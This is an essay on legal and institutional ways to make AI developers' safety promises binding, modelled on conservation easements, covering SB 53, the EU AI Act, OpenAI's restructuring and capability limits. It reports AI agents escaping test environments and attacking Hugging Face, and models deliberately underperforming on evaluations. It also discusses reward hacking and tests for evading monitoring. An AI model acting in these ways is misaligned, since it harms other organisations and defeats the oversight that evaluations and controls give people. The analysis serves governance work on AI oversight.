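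The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted the wording was ambiguous. The state does not appear to have imposed any penalty under the law yet.

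The developer also decides what goes into the framework that the state enforces. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework before SB 53, and in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and the European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two and found the newer one weaker. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations and for stopping further development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities. The newer document doesn't provide for stopping development, and it says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face had never left testing.

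A company that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. The coalition's comparison does not show that OpenAI has stopped following the older framework, but breaking it may now carry less legal risk. If SB 53 set minimum terms, as federal programs do when they buy easements, developers would have less room to weaken their commitments.

New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law must comply with their published frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that auditors must have no financial conflicts and that companies must publish a redacted version of each audit. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the developer still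 chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. Publication may help, since other experts can criticize a careless audit if the redacted version includes enough detail.

California dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. In September 2026 it passed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit may reduce a company's legal liability if its AI causes harm. This gives developers a reason to seek audits, and perhaps to seek lenient ones.

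State laws may not last. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to California's SB 53. Legislatures can also repeal their own laws.

### Europe's voluntary code

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is binding. A company that signs can use the code to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act, and one that does not sign must show this another way. A signatory that ignores the code therefore risks a penalty for violating the Act, but not for breaking its commitment to the code.

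The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Office would have to show that a company had failed to address them. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can also restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, which, unlike SB 53's penalties, is large enough to change its decisions.

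The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By October the Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms, but Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

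### Promises to customers and investors

A developer's promise is easier to enforce if it is part of a contract. A hospital, for example, could pay for a model on the condition that outside experts test every update. If the developer skipped a test, the hospital could seek damages or sometimes a court order, but it would have to prove the breach and usually a loss. Patients generally could not sue unless the contract was meant to give them that right. The hospital could waive the condition in return for a discount, just as the neighbor who paid the farmer for a promise could release her from it for a payment.

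To win damages for securities fraud, investors generally have to prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, that they relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. If the false statement is in the documents for a public share offering, they usually do not have to prove that the company knew it was false. This lower burden of proof will matter more if OpenAI goes ahead with its planned offering.

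But investors' interests can differ from the public's. Suppose a company tells investors that it tests each model for three months but secretly cuts testing to one month. If the faster releases raise its share price, investors have no loss to claim. If a model released too early then causes a disaster and the share price collapses, investors can claim a loss, but only after the harm has happened.

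The closest thing to a securities case so far concerns conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical October 2026 review of the company's conduct, reports that ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine chief executive Sam Altman's business dealings before the offering.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI made some of its most enforceable promises because it needed two attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, later added a for-profit arm, and in 2024 planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and spent more than a year reviewing its plans.

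In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's revised restructuring plan. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests besides its shareholders', and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and Delaware obtained similar commitments.

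The Foundation holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

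OpenAI also agreed to publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, meet regularly with California officials, and appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The attorney general can hire experts to review major transactions at OpenAI's expense.

California can take disputes over the agreement to a court in San Francisco. The agreement specifies no penalties, so the court would have to choose a remedy, perhaps an order to comply. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, which makes it much harder to abandon than a framework that a company can rewrite.

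But some of its most important terms require only notice. OpenAI must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control. That gives the state time to go to court, but no power to veto the change. The Foundation can reduce the safety committee's powers after giving notice, and it can give up the special shares on which its control depends.

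The rule that directors consider only the mission would also be hard to enforce. Suppose the directors released a model despite a warning from staff, and it earned $1 billion. They could argue that getting the model to more people served the mission. OpenAI has previously suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state would need minutes, emails or testimony to show that the money had influenced the directors.

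### The compliance dispute

In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain coalition reviewed public information about 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight because it had no evidence otherwise. It called three potentially noncompliant. The other four were partly kept, uncertain or not yet due. Although the coalition opposed much of the restructuring, it found no clear breach. But it could confirm only a quarter of the commitments from public evidence.

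One potential breach concerned the rule about considering only the mission. On June 27, staff linked suspicious agent activity to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. The company may have put speed ahead of safety, or staff may have misunderstood what they were seeing. A misunderstanding would be a serious failure but might not violate a rule about motives.

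The coalition also questioned whether the company was giving the Foundation enough resources. It found no public evidence that the safety committee, made up of part-time directors, had any dedicated staff. It also could not tell whether anyone had informed the committee about earlier escapes from test environments. The committee cannot use its power to halt a release well if it hears about problems late. That power may not have covered the attack anyway, because it applies to releases and the agents were in testing. However, the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models.

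There is some evidence that the committee acts. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay in releasing a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. Without knowing how long the delays were or what they cost, outsiders cannot tell whether the company accepted them because it respected the committee's authority or because they cost it little.

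OpenAI has since met one deadline. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who serves only on the Foundation's board.

### A holder that is mostly the maker

The OpenAI Foundation is the closest thing this arrangement has to an easement holder, because it is legally separate from the company and has the right to restrain it. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Few people would expect a land trust to object to a developer's new subdivision if the two shared that many directors.

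The Foundation also owns about a quarter of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion. If halting a model lowered the company's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on charity. A land trust does not usually lose money when it stops a landowner from building.

The attorneys general are closer to backup enforcers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Delaware's attorney general as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has some of a holder's rights, since he signed an agreement with OpenAI that he can enforce directly. OpenAI would have to satisfy both offices, much like a landowner who needs a release from two holders.

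An attorney general can compel a company to produce documents without suing, which a land trust normally cannot do. But California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The state also benefits from OpenAI's success. OpenAI's first commitment in the California agreement is to keep its headquarters in the state. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. The state might therefore hesitate to sue, as a land trust might if it needed the goodwill of local landowners.

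Bonta sued anyway, and named the Foundation as a defendant along with the company. A backup enforcer should be able to do this when it thinks the holder has failed. But neither of his claims is for breach of the 2025 agreement. He may have preferred laws that carry penalties and do not require him to prove what directors were thinking. In May, Economic Security Project had publicized a coalition's request that he revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

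### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder who donated about $38 million to OpenAI, also tried to hold it to its original purpose. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had to use them for the purpose he gave them for. He said OpenAI broke that trust by building a for-profit business, and that its leaders unjustly enriched themselves. He asked the court to make the defendants pay more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

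OpenAI replied that the donations had come without a commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company. It also argued that he had sued too late. A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years, so he could not recover for harm before August 2021. Musk answered that he had only understood the breach in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

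After a three-week trial in May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. As Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains, the jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal.

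The verdict also left open whether donors like Musk should be able to bring such cases. Traditionally, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable gift unless the donor had reserved that right, but some courts and states have become more willing to let donors sue. Musk was a useful plaintiff because he could afford a long trial against a company valued at $852 billion, but he also owned a competing AI company and had reason to want OpenAI weakened, whatever happened to its mission. An attorney general does not have that conflict, but the Wyoming ranch case showed that the public may have to wait until one decides to act.

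The time limit for suing is especially awkward when an organization changes in steps. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, took $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023, and removed its limits on investors' profits when it restructured in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 might have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge, but a donor could run out of time by waiting for clearer evidence. The 2025 agreement reduces this problem for California because it has dated, written terms in place of the founders' disputed understanding.

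### Guardians that cost too much

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to oversee the company. The trust holds special shares that let it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and that number is designed to grow to a majority. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, an advantage over a foundation whose wealth depends on the company it oversees. But the trust's main power is choosing directors, and it cannot itself halt a release.

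Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which it presented as a safeguard in case an experimental design went wrong. The public has no clear right to enforce the trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue its directors for failing to balance the public's interests against investors'. For a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough, so a campaign group could in principle buy the right to sue. It would still have to show that the directors had balanced those interests in a wholly unreasonable way, which is hard because the law leaves the balance largely to them.

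The history of Ben & Jerry's suggests that such guardians last only while they cause the parent company little trouble. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. For years the two sides mostly got along. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, so sales continued. The independent board sued, failed to get an emergency order and settled. In late 2025 the brand's new parent, which Unilever had just spun off, introduced term limits that forced out the board's chair and other long-serving members.

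OpenAI's history is similar. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

A guardian can impose costs on a company only up to the cost of removing the guardian. Suppose a delay costs the company $500 million a month, and removing the guardian would cost $200 million in legal fees, departing staff and lost trust. The guardian can safely delay a model for about 12 days. If it insists on three months, the company would save $1.3 billion by removing it. The guardian knows this, so it may never ask for three months.

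These examples are the ones that made the news, and guardians that quietly get their way attract little attention. Kolter's committee delayed two models without any public conflict. Ben & Jerry's independent board lasted for more than twenty years and may have influenced many smaller decisions in that time. But such quiet influence mostly concerns decisions that require little sacrifice from the company, and AI developers created their guardians for the rare decision that requires a large one.

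Stronger legal protection might have helped Ben & Jerry's board, which had contractual rights but whose parent controlled the money and could sell part of the business. It would not have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023, who already had full legal authority to fire Altman. They lost because they could not run the company without its staff and investors, and they had not explained their decision well enough to win support. A guardian that published its reasons and acted under a rule that staff had accepted in advance might have done better.

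Removing a guardian can also be justified. A board might block a useful medical model for a year because its members dislike the chief executive, and patients would be worse off if nobody could replace the board. Shareholders are poorly placed to make that judgment alone, because they gain from removing a strict guardian as well as an unreasonable one. Anthropic's shareholders can remove a guardian on their own if enough of them agree. OpenAI's outside shareholders cannot vote away the Foundation's special shares, but the Foundation's board, which overlaps with the company's, could agree to weaken those shares. The attorney general would then have 21 days to examine the change and decide whether to go to court.

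## What would an AI commitment modelled on an easement look like?

Suppose the three leading AI developers agree that none will train a model above a stated capability level until an outside body has accepted its safeguards. A developer that only adds this promise to its own safety framework can later delete it. For the agreement to hold as the farmer's easement does, someone outside the three companies needs the right and the means to stop a training run.

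The following arrangement draws on the evidence on easements, shared resources and self-regulation. Some of its parts come from existing proposals, but nobody has proposed it as a whole. The figures are only illustrations.

| Part | Term in the agreement | What it copies from land law | Where the copy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Each developer's large computing clusters, plus a special share in the company | An easement attaches to the land | Developers can rent chips elsewhere, and staff can leave |
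| Holder | An independent nonprofit | The land trust | Few experts have no ties to the developers |
| Baseline | Sealed test results and a count of chips on the day of signing | The baseline report | A photograph cannot show what a model can do |
| Monitor | Resident inspectors whom the holder chooses and pays | The right to enter and inspect | Inspectors see trade secrets |
| Defense fund | $300 million, paid in advance | Stewardship funds and Terrafirma | A developer can still outspend it |
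| Backup enforcer | California's attorney general | The attorney general's role in some states | The state profits from the industry |
| Sanction | An order to stop and delete the model, and loss of a bond | An order to tear down the house | Copies and know-how survive |
| Amendment rule | The holder and an independent panel must both agree | Court approval for ending an easement | Models change faster than courts decide |
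| Participation threshold | The agreement starts when all three sign | Nothing, since an easement works alone | Linked promises create antitrust risk |

### What the restriction attaches to

The easement binds buyers the farmer never met because her land can't move and a public record describes it, but an AI developer owns nothing quite like that land.

One option is to attach the commitment to the company's shares. The holder would own a special share, and the company could start a training run above the limit only if the holder voted for it. OpenAI's nonprofit parent already controls the company through special shares. The commitment would bind anyone who bought the company, but it would not bind engineers who left to start a new one, even though they would take much of what they knew with them.

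Model weights would be a worse choice, even though they are the dangerous part, because a thief can copy them and ignore any license conditions. The promise also concerns the next model, whose weights don't exist yet when the developers sign.

Computing hardware is the closest thing to land, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings with huge power supplies, and an inspector can count them. But courts have generally been reluctant to enforce restrictions on movable goods against later buyers. Easement statutes changed that for land, but no statute has done so for chips, so a company that bought them could probably use them as it liked.

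Without a statute to enforce an AI commitment, hardware built into the chips could enforce part of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a developer had used less than a certain amount of computing to train a model, without revealing the exact amount. It could also block any work that broke a set of rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The chip would also stop working if its owner failed to install regular updates, perhaps every three months.

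Petrie and colleagues write mainly about agreements between countries, but their design would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments control the rules. A developer could therefore bind itself by giving the holder that control for a fixed term, such as three years. During that time, the developer's chips would block any training run above a set size unless the holder had licensed it. Unlike an easement, this lock would stop a breach before it began.

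But the lock has serious limits. Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to have weaker security and to handle only simple rules, and a developer could still rent ordinary chips abroad. Counting computing operations is also a poor way to limit capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. California uses that number to help decide which developers its safety law covers most fully. A lock set at the same number would not have stopped most of those models from being trained, so the holder needs a better way to decide which runs to stop.

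### The perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before. Developers usually work with its logarithm, also called the loss:

**L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)**

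Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

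Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to use it alongside other tests. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although this hurt it competitively and it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards.

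The proposal lacks most of what an easement deed contains. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*.

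Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he objected that loss captures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. This can make it far more capable without changing its loss. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates finished models. IT之家 reports the figures:

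| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.88, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. The problem persisted. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

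Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. For example, a developer could leave code out of the first stage of training so that the model scores badly on a test made of code, then teach it to program later. A limit on loss alone would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

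These objections rule out a limit based only on loss. Pachocki, however, acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside the first stage and wanted to combine it with other measurements. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage. An inspector could therefore raise concerns before the developer had built the model, which tests of finished models don't allow.

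### A baseline for three companies

Even if the developers agreed to use loss, they would have trouble comparing their figures. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which no outsider has. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage. One splits it into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 800. The other splits it into 800 tokens with an average loss of 0.95, for a total of 760. The first has the lower loss per token, but the second predicted the passage better.

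The inspectors could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters, which gives 0.20 for the first model and 0.19 for the second. They could also keep a secret collection of text and run every developer's model on it themselves. No company could then prepare for the test, but the comparison still wouldn't be perfectly fair, because a company whose training data resembled the secret text would score better.

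The baseline should also include tests of the finished model. Kaplan suggests measuring general capability, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking this speedup, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Under the agreement, a developer would have to stop when any one of several measures reached its limit, so it could not keep going just by holding down a single score.

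Any fixed test also becomes less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a popular exam, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and a limit set at 95 percent would never have restricted any developer.

A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that still work when a developer has trained its model to underperform is a very difficult open problem. The baseline is therefore the weakest part of an AI commitment modelled on an easement. A land trust can prove there is a third barn, but a developer accused of crossing a capability limit could probably find a respected expert to dispute the accusation.

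### Who holds the right and who does the watching

The holder's board should have no members who work for the developers or own their shares, which would avoid the kind of overlap that exists between the boards of OpenAI's company and its foundation. It would be hard to find enough qualified people. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, complains that one of METR's funders was co-founded by a man who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This shows how small the field is, but not that METR has been lenient.

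The public is the beneficiary of the agreement but generally could not sue to enforce it. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, considers a similar problem, in which people want to make a deal with an AI system that a court would not allow to sue. Under the proposal, the humans would make their promise to a trusted third party. In the discussion of the proposal, one commenter described a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI system's interests, and another suggested putting the promised money in escrow so that the trustees would not be tempted to keep it. Both ideas would suit a holder acting for the public. Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's record of keeping promises, not from the legal mechanism, which is a good reason to choose trustees whom the developers' critics already trust.

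An industry standards body like FINRA, the securities brokers' regulator, could be the holder instead. It would have more expertise than a nonprofit and could fine its members. But without a statute like the one behind FINRA, any developer could leave, and the body might resemble the chemical industry's association more than FINRA. A nonprofit holder with signed contracts is therefore better until Congress passes such a statute.

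The inspectors need to see almost everything, which developers are reluctant to allow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully kept that promise, because even a company with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, and a competitor's progress would also undermine an agreement modelled on an easement. Such an agreement would therefore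 let developers remove secrets from the public version of a report but not from the holder's copy.

How inspectors are paid matters as much as their access. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Gujarat's auditors were lenient under a similar arrangement. The three developers should instead pay a fixed annual fee to the holder, which would assign the inspectors and have other inspectors repeat some of their tests.

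### What a breach would cost

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $4 billion by secretly training past the limit. The inspectors have an 80 percent chance of noticing, and half of detected breaches lead to a sanction. Ignoring reputation, the compliance condition requires a sanction of at least

**$4 billion ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = $10 billion**

If a reliable backup enforcer raised the chance of enforcement from 50 to 80 percent, a bond of $6.25 billion would be enough. Each developer could put that amount in escrow when it signed. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public share sale in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so the sum is not impossible. Neither the holder nor the other developers should receive a forfeited bond, because either would gain from a false accusation.

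A court might refuse to enforce the bond, though. American contract law generally does not let the parties set damages far above the loss they could reasonably expect, and it would be hard to prove any loss from a model that had not yet hurt anyone. A court is more likely to order the developer to stop the run and delete the model. The more profit at stake, the more the developer would lose under such an order, as with an order to tear down houses. But deletion would achieve little if an employee had kept a copy, and the engineers would still remember which methods had worked.

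Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took about two years to reach a verdict, and several generations of models can appear in that time. The agreement should therefore send disputes to arbitrators chosen in advance, who must rule within 14 days while the run stays paused. If a pause costs $500 million a month, a mistaken accusation would cost the developer about $230 million. The developers would have to agree to bear such losses, because repaying even one would take most of the holder's defense fund.

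That fund could pay for five years of litigation at $5 million a month. The developers would pay into it at the start, so none of them could cut off the holder's funding during a dispute.

If the holder did nothing, California's attorney general could enforce the agreement directly, as he can enforce the terms OpenAI accepted in 2025. The federal government might also be able to act as a backup enforcer. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, but only if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer could cross the agreement's limit long before anyone could prove such a risk.

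### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

An easement on one farm does not restrain competition enough to concern a court, but an agreement among the three largest sellers of a product not to improve it too quickly might. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could describe a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the one for cooperative research, offer only partial protection.

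Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the developers have made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. He thinks they should have written safety protocols together and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department antitrust official, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful.

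The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after cooperating on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. The three developers should therefore agree only on minimum safeguards, and each must be free to do more.

The three developers could also try to avoid the problem by signing separate contracts with the holder and making no promises to one another. This would help keep their business secrets from one another. But courts can treat separate contracts as one agreement if each party signed because the others did. The participation threshold, which protects each developer from being the only one to stop, is the best evidence against all three because it states that condition explicitly.

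Officials have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for one. Both may be right, since talking about safety is much easier to defend than agreeing to stop.

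Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly distinguishes warnings about dangerous model behavior from agreements about the pace of development. In 2014, the antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy is a useful model for the warnings but doesn't clearly cover the agreements. The Justice Department also has a review process in which companies can describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it.

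The three developers should use that process before they sign. General guidance is scarce, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared. But a favorable answer would not protect the developers from private lawsuits or from a later administration that changed its mind, and only a statute could do so reliably.

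### Amodei's plan for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes such a statute. He thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to stop AI development altogether, but he wants to slow it enough for safety work to keep up. His outline has five parts:

- Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- A government agency or licensed independent organizations would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
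- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards.

The last of these would turn the three developers' promise into a law, with an agency setting the levels. It would bind companies that never volunteered. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because rivals that obey a law don't have to agree with one another to slow down. UA.News points out that Altman and Brockman's statement does not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

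The waiting period would matter more as development sped up. If a company took a year to build each model, a 90-day wait would add at most 25% to that time. If AI shortened the work to three months, the same wait could double the time per model. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models.

Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it bars itself from using a new model for capabilities research for the first 14 days. These are real sacrifices, but no outsider has the right to enforce them, so Anthropic could drop them as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

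Companies might also game their risk reports under the proposed law. thezvi doubts that a determined company would find this hard, and notes that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another for its own use. An agency would need to run its own tests, as the holder would.

### Rivals outside the agreement

A developer that stops at the limit gives everyone else time to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models in several ways, such as training their own models on those models' answers, so they would slow down too if American developers stopped producing stronger models.

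This makes restraint less of a sacrifice than it first appears, but the three developers would be accepting a fixed limit that a rival who keeps advancing will eventually reach. On ChinaTalk's figures, that would probably take more than seven months, which is enough time for some safety work but not for an open-ended pause.

The agreement therefore needs a release clause. If an outsider exceeded the limit, the holder could free the three developers or raise the limit to match. Developers' own frameworks contain similar exceptions for competitors' actions, but here the holder would decide after examining the evidence, so a developer could not free itself by citing a rumor about a rival.

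### Government override and capture

No private agreement can bind the government. When the government condemns land under an easement, it must pay for the easement, but it might order an AI developer to train a stronger model for national security without paying the public for the lost protection. The government could also make restraint expensive, as Mato Grosso did when it withdrew tax breaks from soy traders. President Trump has dismissed the developers' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

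The agreement can at least limit the damage. A developer ordered to go past the limit would have to tell the holder, if the law allowed it, and could go only as far as the order required. The other two developers would still be bound unless the holder released them. A developer that wanted an excuse might quietly ask for such an order, so the holder should publish each one it is free to disclose.

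Critics also fear that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, has accused Silicon Valley's largest AI companies of trying to shape the rules in their own favor. This objection is strong against a licensing law that imposes high fixed costs, but weaker against a private agreement that restricts only its members, since a newcomer would gain from their restraint.

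But the three companies could still benefit at the public's expense. Each spends heavily to stay ahead of the others, and a joint pause would let them all cut back while still charging customers for existing models. They might therefore prefer a limit that lasted too long, so they should have no vote on whether the safeguards are good enough. Any other developer should be able to join on the same terms, with fees in proportion to its revenue.

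### If the limit turns out to be wrong

The 0.88 example shows how easily a sensible-looking rule can restrain the wrong model. The agreement should therefore state its purpose separately from its current tests and limits, as an easement deed separates protecting a habitat from the particular uses it bans. The purpose might be that people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. An independent technical panel could revise the tests and limits every six months.

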